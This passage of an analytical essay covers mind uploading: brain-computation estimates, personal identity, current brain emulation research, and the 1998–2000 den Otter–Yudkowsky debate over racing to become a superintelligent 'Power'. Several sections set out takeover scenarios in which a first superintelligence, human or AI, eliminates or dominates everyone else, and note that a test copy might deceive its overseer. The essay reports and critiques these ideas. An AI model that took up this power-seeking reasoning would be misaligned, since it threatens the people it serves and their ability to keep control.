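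An upload would need far more than Landauer's figure, which covers only what people remember. It leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle and the machinery that uses the memories. Merkle settled on 10^18 bits, enough to describe every neuron, every synapse and every nerve impulse. This is 125 petabytes, or about 4,000 hard disks of 30 terabytes each.

For computing power he settled on 10^16 operations per second, though the estimates available to him varied by a factor of 10,000.

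| Source | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Scaling up from the retina | 10^13 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy use | At most 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, 1993 | Energy use | At most 3 × 10^12 |
| Merkle, 1993 | Scaling up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1993 | Counting synapses | 10^16 |

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because researchers understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system. The retina sends the brain a million results about ten times a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10^13 instructions per second for the whole brain.

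Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, instead estimated an upper limit on the brain's computing power. The brain has about 10 watts available for computing. Dividing that by the energy needed to send a nerve impulse one millimeter, roughly the distance between synapses, gives the largest number of synapse operations the brain can perform per second. Merkle calculated this energy from the charge needed to change the voltage across the nerve's membrane, and thought his answer unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Four years later he calculated it from the current through the membrane's open channels and got a figure about 600 times as high, so the method is evidently less reliable than he thought.

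The estimates also measure two different things. Scaling up from the retina estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's job by whatever method a programmer finds efficient. Counting synapses estimates the power needed to imitate the brain's tissue, as an upload must. According to a later investigation for Open Philanthropy, 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough for an AI to perform tasks as well as the human brain. If imitating the tissue takes ten or a thousand times as much, a computer may be powerful enough for an AI years before it can run an upload.

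Merkle expected that early in the twenty-first century a machine with the memory and speed he had specified would fit into a cubic centimeter. About ten of the chips companies now use to train AI can do 10^16 simple operations a second, but the disks needed for the memory would alone fill several tall cabinets.

### A thousand times faster

After Moravec's operation, the patient's computer has a speed control. The surgeon set it to "slow" during the operation so that the program would keep pace with the remaining brain. The patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster, doing a year's work in less than nine hours. Moravec imagined having hours to respond to what had once needed an instant reaction, but at that speed a second would feel like only about 17 minutes. Krieger and colleagues expected a speedup of hundreds to thousands of times.

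The upload could also keep a backup on tape. If an accident destroyed the computer, someone could load the tape into another one, and the person would lose only what had happened since the last backup. A laser could transmit the upload to another planet. The person could also run several copies at once. Moravec imagined the copies having separate adventures and later merging their memories, each labeled with the body it came from. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected copying to push wages down.

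Finally, uploads could edit themselves. Moravec thought they would start with boredom, which keeps people from wasting time but would seriously hamper someone for whom each minute felt like most of a day. They would then enlarge their short-term memory to hold longer trains of thought, and their long-term memory because a month would feel like most of a century. They would also borrow knowledge and skills from one another. Moravec wrote that people would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences.

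An uploaded mind could be sped up and copied because it would run on a computer, but it could modify itself only if somebody understood the program. A brain scan produces an enormous list of neurons and connections with no explanation of what any of them is for. Vinge saw it as an advantage that uploading works without a theory of intelligence, but the lack of a theory makes the result harder to improve.

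Vinge told the list that uploading "in its most conservative form" gives only weak superhumanity. The uploads would think faster, but they "would not become much greater within themselves". Even if they lived forever, they could develop only as far as the original design of their brains allowed. His 1993 essay had illustrated this limit with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which would never gain human insight however long it had to think.

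Weak superhumanity would still matter a great deal to everyone else. If an upload can do a year's thinking overnight, an ordinary person has little chance against it in any contest of thought, even if the upload is no cleverer. But an upload that relied on speed alone might have little chance against a better-designed mind.

### The woman in the chair

Merkle also proposed a test of whether an upload is still the same person. Any model of a brain will eventually behave differently from the original, because small errors grow, as they do in weather forecasts. But heat, cosmic rays and last night's dinner disturb a real brain too. Merkle thought that if uploading changed someone less than a beer or a night's sleep would, and neither they nor anybody else could tell the difference, there was little reason to say that a fake had replaced them.

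Merkle's test measures how good the copy is, but it doesn't show that copying moves anyone. Suppose a clinic scans a woman's brain without damaging it and starts the upload while she is still in the chair. The upload remembers her childhood, recognizes her friends and says that it feels fine, so it passes the test. If the staff offer to destroy her original brain on the grounds that she has already left it, she will probably refuse.

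Moravec thought the woman would have nothing to fear. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he contrasted body identity with pattern identity. Under body identity, a person is a particular lump of matter, so copying never transfers them. Under pattern identity, a person is the pattern and process going on in their head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which traveled from his brain through a computer into many printed books but was still one message, and would last until every copy was gone. On this view, if the clinic destroyed either the woman or her upload at the moment of copying, she would survive as the other.

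He added that the two would gradually diverge. Once they had lived separately for a year, killing one would be murdering a unique human being. If one were killed after only a few minutes, little would be lost, and any terror the woman felt would be an "evolutionary hangover" from the time when each person existed in only one copy.

By the same rule, however, the woman would become a different person over an ordinary year. Moravec partly accepted this, writing that an old backup contains a slightly different person from the one who made it. His view is consistent if survival is a matter of degree. But the woman is worried that her experiences are about to stop, and the comparison with a message leaves this out. Burning one copy of a book takes nothing from the text, because no copy has experiences. Pattern identity also rules out one of Moravec's own methods, because a computer that has learned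 to imitate someone by watching from behind their glasses might fool all their friends while running a completely different process.

Max More approached the problem through academic philosophy. More (2014), in *The Diachronic Self*, a doctoral dissertation he finished in 1995 and later put online, built on the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit held that a person's existence over time consists in nothing more than certain connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting dispositions. Most people who accept this also think the connections must have the right kind of cause. In *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1*, More compared four views of what that cause must be:

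- On the narrow view, it must be the normal one, the continued existence of the same brain. No upload would then be the original person.
- On the wide view, any reliable process will do. A good enough scanner would qualify.
- On the view More defended, the process may even be indirect and unreliable, provided that the earlier person plays a crucial part in producing the later one. One of his examples is a society in the year 2330 that reconstructs the dead from other people's memories and from physical traces.
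- On the extreme view, no causal connection is necessary. An exact duplicate that came about by pure chance would also be the same person.

More's view readily allows an upload to be the same person, because the woman's brain clearly plays a crucial part in producing her upload. But it doesn't settle which of them is her while she is still alive, because both have the right kind of cause. Parfit's criterion for identity requires that there be only one candidate, so a person with two continuers is identical to neither. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed instead that a person continues as whatever later being is closest to them, if it is close enough. On his view, the upload is somebody else as long as the woman lives, because she is the closest continuer, but it is her if she dies as the scan finishes.

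The question is harder if the woman dies an hour after the scan. Nozick thought it unfair that someone should be "doomed by an echo of his former self", and considered the possibility that the person moves to the new body only when the old one dies. Max More agreed that a short overlap might be acceptable and one of several years would not, but saw no clear way to say how long was too long. The woman's survival would then depend on how soon after the scan her old body died, which is a strange result for a theory of identity.

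More's account is more useful for the changes that come after uploading. He pointed out that someone who keeps half of their characteristics might have lost the other half and gained nothing, or might have lived for centuries and added so much that the half they kept is a tiny part of the whole. Parfit's connections are equally strong in both cases, but More thought that nearly everyone would prefer the second. It follows that people shouldn't care about their future selves only in proportion to how much those selves resemble them. An upload who edits their own mind for a century could have little in common with the original person and still be the future self that person wanted.

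Alexander Chislenko, a member of the list, saw the same difficulty in the Singularity as a whole. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate, he wrote that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when every change is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". His advice was to drop the outdated idea of a fixed identity and "think of yourself as a process".

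That may help someone who is afraid of changing too much. It doesn't help the woman in the chair, because a process can split. Hers now has one branch running in the computer and another in her head. If the clinic destroys her brain, the branch she is in ends.

Chalmers divides the dispute into two questions, whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. To answer the first, he imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with silicon parts that respond exactly as the originals did, so the patient's behavior never changes. If consciousness disappears, it must either vanish when a single tiny part is replaced, which is hard to believe, or fade gradually. But a patient whose consciousness was fading would still insist that nothing had changed, and so would be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that consciousness stays.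 People who think consciousness requires living tissue can accept the fading, strange as it is, and on their view the upload is not a person at all.

Chalmers gives arguments both for and against an upload being the same person. Suppose someone uploads a man named Dave without harming him, as the clinic did with the woman. It is natural to say that the man is still Dave and the upload is not. But if the upload isn't Dave while the man lives, it is hard to see how killing the man could make it Dave, so destructive uploading would be death. Now suppose Dave has 1% of his brain replaced each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so he is still Dave at the end. If he survives the process over 100 months, he should also survive it over a few hours, or even a few seconds. He would then also survive destructive uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once.

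The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the first is that Dave survives as both the man and the upload, even though neither is strictly identical to the original Dave. He thinks the pessimist's best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages matter because they preserve the person through the change. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading, and he considers gradual uploading the safest kind.

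Philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. Experiments are unlikely to settle the question, because the upload will have the original person's memories and so will say it is that person whichever side is right.

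Gradual replacement gives people the best reason to think they would survive the transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be only one of them afterward. It avoids producing two people only because the surgeon throws the removed tissue away. If the surgeon kept the cells alive and put them back together, the woman would wake up in her old brain and find that an upload had been living as her in the meantime. Anyone with access to the upload's program can also copy it, and neither copy will have the better claim to be her.

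### From worms to mice

No one had uploaded a person by December 2026, or come close. Max Schons, who led a large review of the field, explains in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that emulation means replicating the architecture that produces an animal's behavior, so a program that only behaves like the animal doesn't count. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections and building models from both. A complete map of the connections is called a connectome.

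The first connectome, published in 1986, was that of a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Forty years later, still no program does everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it gives only limited information about how strongly they affect one another and how that changes as the animal learns.

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A team led by Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the review, turned it into a working model. *Notable Progress Has Been Made in Whole Brain Emulation* explains that the model uses "leaky integrate and fire" neurons. Each neuron adds incoming signals to a total that gradually decays, and fires if the total passes a threshold. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons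 that make a real fly feed. The team also shuffled the connection strengths to see how much the result depended on the actual wiring.

That is good evidence that a connectome and very simple model neurons can reproduce some reflexes. But the model had no body, and predicting which neurons make a fly feed falls far short of reproducing a particular fly, including whatever it has learned. An upload would have to reproduce a particular human in the same sense.

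Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. It had also recorded tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Having both a map and recordings of the same tissue is rare. In *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, the review's announcement, Schons describes a widening gap between the size of the connectomes researchers can map and the much smaller number of neurons they can record. He recommends working on animals with fewer than a million neurons, where whole-brain recording is already possible, to find out which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

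The Extropians spent much of their effort estimating how powerful a computer they would need. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* reports that hardware is no longer the main obstacle and that the field mostly lacks "more and higher quality experimental data". It compares twelve landmark simulations and finds that they modeled connections well, but that researchers had done little to check whether the simulations behaved like real animals.

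Mapping is also expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total, so better software could save most of the money.

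At the Wellcome Trust's prices, mapping a mouse brain costs $100 to $300 per neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at that rate would cost at least $9 trillion. The review projects that the price, which was about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, will fall to about $1 by 2030, which would put a human connectome within a $100 billion budget. Scanning would also be slow, because a human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the speed the Wellcome Trust assumed, 10,000 microscopes would need about 30 years. Unless scanning gets much faster, this alone rules out a 1999 guess that the first human upload would come in 2040.

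In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to emulating brains.

Merkle's plan also requires that someone be able to recover a dead person's memories from the structure of their brain. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, and the Brain Preservation Foundation run a journal club that reviews attempts to do this. The foundation gives awards for promising papers, with an eventual grand prize of $100,000 for the first true demonstration that someone can read a non-trivial memory from a still image of a brain, such as a map of its synapses. No one had claimed the grand prize as of December 2025.

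## Could a person survive the Singularity by uploading first?

Nobody could upload in the 1990s either, but some Extropians were already arguing over who should do it first. A mailing list member who signed himself den Otter was the most persistent advocate of uploading before anyone built a superintelligence. Between September 1998 and March 2000 he argued about it with Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an AI as soon as possible.

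The argument began during the same two weeks as Vinge's appearance on the list. Yudkowsky had written that superintelligences might take people apart for spare atoms because it was efficient, and that he was willing to accept this. Den Otter quoted the passage in his first reply, and two days later wrote that he wouldn't be satisfied even if an uploaded copy of himself lived on in his place, let alone some completely alien form of life.

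### "Any kind of Power which isn't you"

Members of the list called a superintelligence that ordinary people cannot resist a Power, a word they took from Vinge's fiction. To become one was to transcend. Den Otter gave the bluntest version of his case on March 25, 1999. Together with what he wrote in other posts, it runs:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence or turn into one, probably within a few decades.
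2. People can neither predict a Power nor resist it, so they will be completely at its mercy.
3. A Power has no use for people and some reason to get rid of them.
4. If you become the Power yourself, you keep some control over what happens to you.
5. You should therefore "delay the Singularity at (almost?) any cost" until you can transcend.

He did not care whether the Power started out as a program or as another person. He would rather have no Singularity than one that put him "at the mercy of posthuman Gods", and he thought all libertarians would have to agree.

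Den Otter explained why a Power would want to get rid of people in an exchange with Max More. More had objected that omnipotence is a fantasy, that even ultraintelligent beings should gain from cooperation, and that uploaded humans would simply be more people to trade with. But More agreed that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, and that it made sense to deal with them from a position of strength. Den Otter answered that a superintelligence would never need company, because it could remove its own wish for company. It wouldn't need partners either, because it could build itself more computing modules and would have billions of years to solve any problem. Other minds would therefore bring it no benefit, he argued, and their value would be negative because they might have hostile goals and would use up resources.

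Economists have long known that trade can benefit someone even when their partner is worse at everything. But a Power would trade with people only if it gained more by trading than by taking what they had. Den Otter's pessimism is therefore easier to defend when a Power faces ordinary humans than when it faces equals, who could fight back.

The claim that you would be safe if you became the Power yourself is weaker. Michael Lorrey, another member, suggested screening the first uploads with lie detectors and making them take an oath of office. Den Otter answered that good liars would pass, that the rich would refuse to take part, and that the ethics of an upgraded mind could change unpredictably anyway, so even the most benevolent person might become a genocidal Power. By the same reasoning, upgrading could do this to den Otter, who had no way to know what he would want as a Power.

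In July 1999, Yudkowsky argued that if upgrading made everyone selfish, it would probably change so much else that den Otter wouldn't call the result himself. Den Otter replied that he was no longer who he had been at two, five or twelve but still considered himself the same person. He could accept any change as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control while it happened. He later added that he wanted "to feel the glory of ascension *personally*". So he expected that going first would let his own experience continue, but he could not also expect the Power to share his present wishes.

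### The Singularity Club

Den Otter didn't think one person could do this alone. According to the plan den Otter (1998) quotes in *Singularity mailing list*, transhumanists should watch the relevant technologies, acquire wealth "by any effective means" and set up a research facility for superintelligence. Mitchell Porter, another member, responded by starting a mailing list.

The following day den Otter named the project the "Singularity Club". Its members would pool their talents and money and watch one another closely. They could move to space if a world war threatened. When the technology was ready, they would all upload and augment themselves at the same moment, and after that, he wrote, "all bets are off". Anyone could join. He had told hundreds of people about the coming changes through the web, but almost nobody would listen.

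Den Otter thought transhumanists had a huge advantage because so few other people saw what was coming. Yudkowsky pointed out that they had no money or power, and that a nanotechnology company such as Zyvex or the laboratories at MIT might have an edge. Den Otter agreed that the lack of money was a major flaw. It was especially serious for his plan because he didn't expect uploading ever to become cheap. He told Lorrey that a few laboratories would build expensive prototypes and that the Singularity would follow quickly. In July 1999 he advised anyone serious about survival to be in the first wave of uploads and "be sure to get rich".

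The club would need to test the procedure before its members used it. Den Otter proposed starting with animals, then moving on to people who didn't understand what uploading could do for them, since anyone who did might take the chance to transcend. Yudkowsky asked whether he planned to grab derelicts off the street. Den Otter replied that he wouldn't need to, because serious gamers would line up to enter the "ultimate game". If the procedure left the brain intact and consciousness could be switched back to it, they would run little risk, but they would still be agreeing to an experiment whose purpose the club had hidden from them.

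Animal tests might show that a mind survives the transfer, but they would reveal little about what happens when a person then becomes far more intelligent. Yudkowsky asked how den Otter would test that. Den Otter answered that he would experiment on copies of himself. After uploading, he would run a copy much more slowly than himself, change its settings, and then either delete it or merge with it. If the change worked, he would make the same change to himself and start again. Yudkowsky wondered whether the copies would object to being killed.

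Safe testing would also be slow. Suppose an upload thinks a thousand times faster than a human and runs its test copy at human speed. Watching the copy live through one year would take a calendar year, which the upload would experience as a thousand years. A rival who skipped the tests could use that year to get ahead. The copy might also be clever enough to deceive the upload, even while running a thousand times slower.

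By March 2000 the plan had become more detailed. Den Otter now wanted a "dumb" computer to run the upload sequence, after tests on rodents, dogs and monkeys. Each member might be uploaded into a self-sufficient "escape capsule" and shot into space, so that any conflict would be between separate machines. Or they could all enter one computer and fight or merge there. He admitted that a group mind might not appeal to individualists, but thought it could be a reasonable compromise.

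### One chance in a thousand

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the plan could save only one person. If every Power is a deadly threat to everybody else, the first one will not allow a second. In March 1999 Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being that one person at one in six billion to begin with, and at no more than one in a hundred under any assumptions. Everyone who accepted the argument would also have a reason to sabotage everyone else, a situation he called a "snake-pit".

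Den Otter's club was meant to avoid this by having several hundred or several thousand members upload together. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened the debate after some months and said that nobody could upload a thousand people at once before 2015. A few days later he added that a larger club was no better for its members, because if only one of a thousand can end up as the Power, each has at most a 0.1% chance. He compared this with a 30% chance that an AI would turn out well.

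Den Otter asked where these figures came from. Yudkowsky said that the 0.1% followed from symmetry and that the 30% was "pulled out of thin air". Den Otter replied that the true figure for AI might then be even lower than 0.1%, and that a 0.1% share of control was still better than none. This last claim is true only if leaving the matter to others gives no chance at all.

Den Otter also denied that he had six billion rivals. He thought they were a small financial and technological elite, many of whom didn't understand what their own machines could do. Yudkowsky had asked whether he would prefer the certainty of one six-billionth of the Solar System's mass or a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it. Den Otter would take the certainty, but he thought the example's odds were unrealistically bad. One six-billionth of the Solar System is about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest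 asteroid, which is plenty for one person. Yudkowsky had made the same point about the club, arguing that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass.

Den Otter's better reply was that several Powers might survive together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a nuclear war partly because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. If this could work for "highly irrational monkeys", he argued, it should work for superintelligences. He therefore raised the club's odds from 0.1% to between 10% and 70%, the range Yudkowsky gave for AI. This argument fits his view that a Power would get rid of people, because people could not strike back.

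Yudkowsky accepted that such a standoff might be physically possible and gave it a 20–40% chance of being stable if the members ever reached it. He didn't believe they could, because they would have to stay equally capable all the way from a basement laboratory to independent hardware, and "upgrading is an inherently runaway process". The first member able to rewrite their own program would pull ahead of the others. He called this the Highlander scenario, after the film in which immortals fight until only one is left.

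How much a head start matters depends on how speed grows. If every member doubles in speed every two years, one who starts a day early is only about 0.1% faster than the others. But on Yudkowsky's 1996 schedule, speed becomes infinite after four years, so a member who starts a day early reaches infinite speed when the others are only about a thousand times as fast as when they began. The club could therefore survive small timing errors with steady doubling, but not on Yudkowsky's schedule.

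Den Otter thought that simple AIs might keep the members in step for a while, but that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself". Yudkowsky thought an easier solution was an AI that stayed more powerful than any member and prevented them from harming one another. He called it a Sysop, after the system operators who run shared computers. He argued that the members would need a peace treaty and couldn't trust a human judge or one another to enforce it. If they could build an AI reliable enough to protect a thousand uploads, they could also build one to protect everybody, and would no longer need to upload first.

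Den Otter didn't want to depend on a Sysop, because a fault might make it dangerous and nobody would be able to stop it. He would switch one on only in a desperate situation, such as runaway nanomachines eating the planet. He wrote that he would "rather fight a thousand peers than one massively superior Power", and Yudkowsky answered that anyone who has to fight loses.

The club also needed recruits, and it had little to offer them. Yudkowsky imagined an appeal for volunteers to help develop nanotechnology so that the members could conquer the world, turn into gods and crush the volunteers like bugs. Den Otter replied that anybody who joined would get an equal chance to upload. But by his own account of Powers, people who didn't join could expect nothing good from the club, so they had good reason to stop it. Yudkowsky expected that if den Otter ever became rich enough to try uploading alone,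 someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories". He argued that a large organization able to upload someone would be far more likely to choose a person known for respecting other people's goals, and concluded that altruism was the best strategy even for the selfish.

### The second wave

Yudkowsky also asked why anyone would want to be first. If the first uploads were kind, it would be much safer to wait and follow them. The earliest scans would probably be rough and destructive, and the people scanned would be "suicide volunteers". Den Otter didn't expect the survivors to be kind. He thought even an early superintelligence would find people so slow and messy that it would hardly bother to help them, and he asked whether people respect ants.

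An illustration with invented numbers shows what this disagreement is worth. Suppose the first person to upload has a 0.5 chance of surviving and later ones, thanks to what everyone has learned, have a chance of 0.95. Let *c* be the chance that the first successful upload spares the rest. Someone who waits then survives with a chance of 0.95 × *c*. Going first is better only if

0.5 > 0.95 × *c*,

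which means that *c* must be below about 0.53.

Den Otter thought *c* was close to zero, so he was right to prefer going first. Yudkowsky, who expected superintelligences made from people to be no kinder than AIs, told him the chance of a benevolent one was a coin flip. At *c* = 0.5, the chance of survival is 0.475 for waiting and 0.5 for going first, which is nearly the same. But if the first uploads really are suicide volunteers, with a survival chance of only 0.1, going first is better only when *c* is below about 0.11.

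The illustration assumes that you can choose to be first, but hardly anyone can. Suppose instead that you enter a race in which you have one chance in a thousand of being first and otherwise end up in the second wave. With *c* = 0.1, your chance of survival is 9.50% if you stay out and 9.54% if you enter. If the race adds more than about 0.4% to the risk of a war that kills everyone, you are better off staying out.

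If *c* is only 0.001, your chances are tiny either way, but entering the race improves them by half. Entering is then worthwhile even if it adds a 30% risk that everyone dies. Den Otter's plan therefore depends on his being almost certain that no other Power would spare him. If he was merely worried that none would, he should not have been willing to delay the Singularity almost regardless of the consequences.

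### Twenty years behind

Someone who wanted to upload first also had to be able to do so before anybody built a superintelligent AI. In July 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that, if progress continued at its current rate and no Singularity intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, AI in 2020, the first upload in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. By those dates, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years and stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40 years to give everyone a chance to upload first.

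Den Otter corrected the calculation. He needed only the first wave of uploads, in 2040, so he would have to prevent war for 25 years and hold back AI for 20, which he called "very hard, but feasible". He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own plan left five years between nanotechnology and AI, long enough for nanotechnology to destroy civilization if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky said.

Yudkowsky had taken the 2040 date from Merkle's estimate for uploading one person with an effort the size of the Manhattan Project. He believed this meant destructive uploading, which den Otter had ruled out because he thought a scanned copy would be of no use to him. Den Otter wanted a gradual and reversible procedure, which he said was little more than fancy neurosurgery. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting uploading kiosks in the supermarket, and didn't expect it until 2060. If Yudkowsky was right, den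 Otter's wish to remain himself throughout would delay his uploading by another twenty years.

Yudkowsky even doubted that humans could ever develop uploading on their own. He thought a faithful upload would require a smarter-than-human mind to supervise it. In that case nobody could upload first, because a superintelligence would already have to exist. Den Otter called these mere assumptions and argued that if people could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, they could probably upload a human.

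Because den Otter was behind, he considered slowing down his rivals. He remarked, with a winking face, that it wouldn't be hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that it would take one bullet, but said this would delay AI by only a few years and would do more damage to den Otter's side, because he was also working on ways to enhance human intelligence. He compared the idea to steering a car by shooting out the tires. He added that programmers could hide an AI project with encryption, while an uploading project would be harder to hide because it needed equipment and patients. Asked what he meant by curbing AI, den Otter later made the milder suggestion that private individuals could contact the leading scientists and their funders and explain that the research might wipe out humanity.

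The two also disagreed about how dangerous a delay would be. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He argued that turning a human into a Power would require nanotechnology far more advanced than one person would need to destroy the world. Nuclear weapons had been survivable because few countries could afford a large arsenal, and each could see what the others were building. With nanotechnology, a single person in a laboratory might produce a complete arsenal within hours.

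Den Otter found it reassuring that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the technology was developed. He also believed that terrorists had not used nuclear or biological weapons, although a religious group in Oregon had poisoned salad bars with salmonella in 1984 and made about 750 people ill. He argued that most people would survive even a full nuclear war and some would survive a plague of nanomachines, but a hostile AI would kill everybody.

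The danger of waiting depends mostly on the yearly risk of extinction. If a war that kills everyone has a 3% chance of happening each year, the chance of surviving an extra 20 years is about 54%. At 0.5% a year, it is about 90%. A 20-year delay is a terrible idea in the first case, but in the second it might be worthwhile for someone who expects AI to be hostile. 2015 passed without nanotechnology of this kind, so the wait has been less dangerous so far than Yudkowsky feared. But he was right that AI would advance much faster than uploading.

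In a message that den Otter quoted, Xiaoguang Li, who had followed the debate, judged the logic of both sides nearly flawless and thought they differed in what felt self-evident to them. This fairly describes their disagreement over whether personal survival matters more than anything else, but not their disagreements over the dates and the risk of war, about which at least one of them had to be wrong.

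### Nowhere far enough away

Den Otter planned to be away from Earth if war came before uploading. In March 1999 he proposed a spacecraft that could support its passengers for at least ten years, or a settlement on Mars based on an enlarged version of Mars Direct, the engineer Robert Zubrin's plan for a relatively cheap expedition. Research on uploading would continue there at full speed. If Yudkowsky's dates were right, though, the settlers would have to survive for 25 years after nanotechnology arrived, while making advances that had taken all of Earth's industry to prepare.

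Yudkowsky called the idea impractical and asked why he should help to build a colony if only den Otter was going to transcend. Three months later he also argued against watching the Singularity from space. When Brian Atkins, another member, said it might be nice to observe it from a distance, Yudkowsky answered that the next galaxy wasn't far enough. He reasoned that older civilizations must have had the same idea, yet no cautious survivors have spread across the universe and arrived here. This assumes that older civilizations existed. Den Otter later suggested that intelligent life might be extremely rare and humans the first, which explains the absence of such survivors equally well.

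Den Otter conceded in March 2000 that going to space would help against nanotechnology but not much against AI, so the two agreed on the main point. Going to space could therefore give people time to upload only if those who stayed on Earth didn't build an AI first.

### Could a small group get so far ahead?

Both sides assumed that whoever transcended first would have power over everyone else. Sandberg examined this idea in his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate. He accepted that a few people with a useful new technology gain an advantage, which helps them get the next one early. If technology advances faster than it spreads, the differences will grow, and one small group might dominate everyone.

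But technology also spreads, through trade, open publication and imitation, and Sandberg thought it was spreading faster than before. In the 1980s, when almost all mobile phone owners were rich, Swedes nicknamed the phone the "yuppie's teddy bear". By 1998 a sizable share of the population had one, and owning one was no longer a sign of status. Sandberg argued similarly that genetic enhancement could produce an upper class only if it took longer than a human generation to spread, which he considered highly unlikely. On this view, no single technology gives its owners a lasting advantage, because others get it too.

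The argument works only if others catch up before the leaders use their lead. Mobile phones took about a decade to spread. An upload who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else gets 83 years of thinking from a one-month lead. Sandberg's examples are therefore good evidence against den Otter's plan if reaching superintelligence takes many years, but poor evidence if it takes weeks.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, doubted that there would be a clear first upload. In a July 1999 exchange with den Otter, he wrote that uploading was much harder than its supporters realized. He thought connecting brains to computers would be easier and would make people more intelligent long before anyone could upload completely. By the time complete uploading was possible, a significant part of the population should already be running mostly in software, with the brain as one component among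 many. A club that waited for complete uploading would find many people ahead of it.

Someone who came second might also be in less danger than den Otter assumed. In the same 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen distinguished a Dominant AI, which seizes control of everything people care about controlling, from a Limited AI, which doesn't. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to rule, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. They might not compete with people for resources either. Humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly occupy different niches.

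This is a good objection to the claim that a Power must get rid of people. But a Power could be dangerous without competing with people, just as a builder who has nothing against ants may pour concrete over their nest. Bacteria are also an odd comparison for someone concerned with their own survival, because bacteria flourish as a group even though people kill them by the billion when washing their hands.

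### Waiting in the freezer

People who expected to lose the race, or to die before it started, could have themselves frozen. Den Otter had signed up for this. He thought he would most likely fail and die, but that he might as well try "since there is nothing to lose". He gave the same reason for pursuing the Singularity Club.

The reason is better for cryonics than for the club. In Merkle's table there really is nothing to lose apart from the fee, because anyone who doesn't sign up dies anyway. A similar table for the race to upload looks different:

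| | The first Power would be kind | The first Power would be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the race | You live | You die |
| Try to upload first | You live, unless the attempt or the delay kills you | You die, unless you win |

Someone who enters the race to upload first has something to lose, because they might live if they stayed out. But den Otter wrote that if uploading didn't work, there was "nothing lost, eh?" Yudkowsky answered that they would lose time they didn't have.

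Cryonics also leaves its patients helpless, which is the position den Otter most wanted to avoid. A frozen person can't run, hide or bargain, and depends first on the staff who refill the liquid nitrogen and then on whoever has the power to revive them. A hostile first Power would presumably not spare the freezers, and a war that destroyed the industry around them would be just as fatal. Den Otter recognized that freezing was no protection during the Singularity itself. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted, he wrote that anyone facing an operation with a 10–70% chance of survival would want a cryonics team standing by, but that in the "Singularity Game" there were "no backups and no second chances".

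Cryonics is therefore a way to join the second wave late. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a frozen patient has a one in five chance of staying well enough preserved until a Power exists. If the Power is kind with probability *c* and later uploads survive with probability 0.95, the patient's chance is 0.19 × *c*. This is a fifth of what a living person gets by waiting, but someone who will die before a Power exists has no better option.

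## Was it wiser to enhance people or to build AI?

Uploading was the slowest route to superintelligence that anyone on the list proposed. Implants, drugs or better computers might make people smarter much sooner, without anyone leaving their body. Vinge called this intelligence amplification (IA), to contrast it with AI. If IA worked first, the first Power would have started out as a person. Den Otter much preferred that to an AI, at least if he was the person. Yudkowsky had studied ways to rewire the brain before he turned to AI, and he came to think that a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself, a belief he later decided could have killed everyone.

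### The easier road

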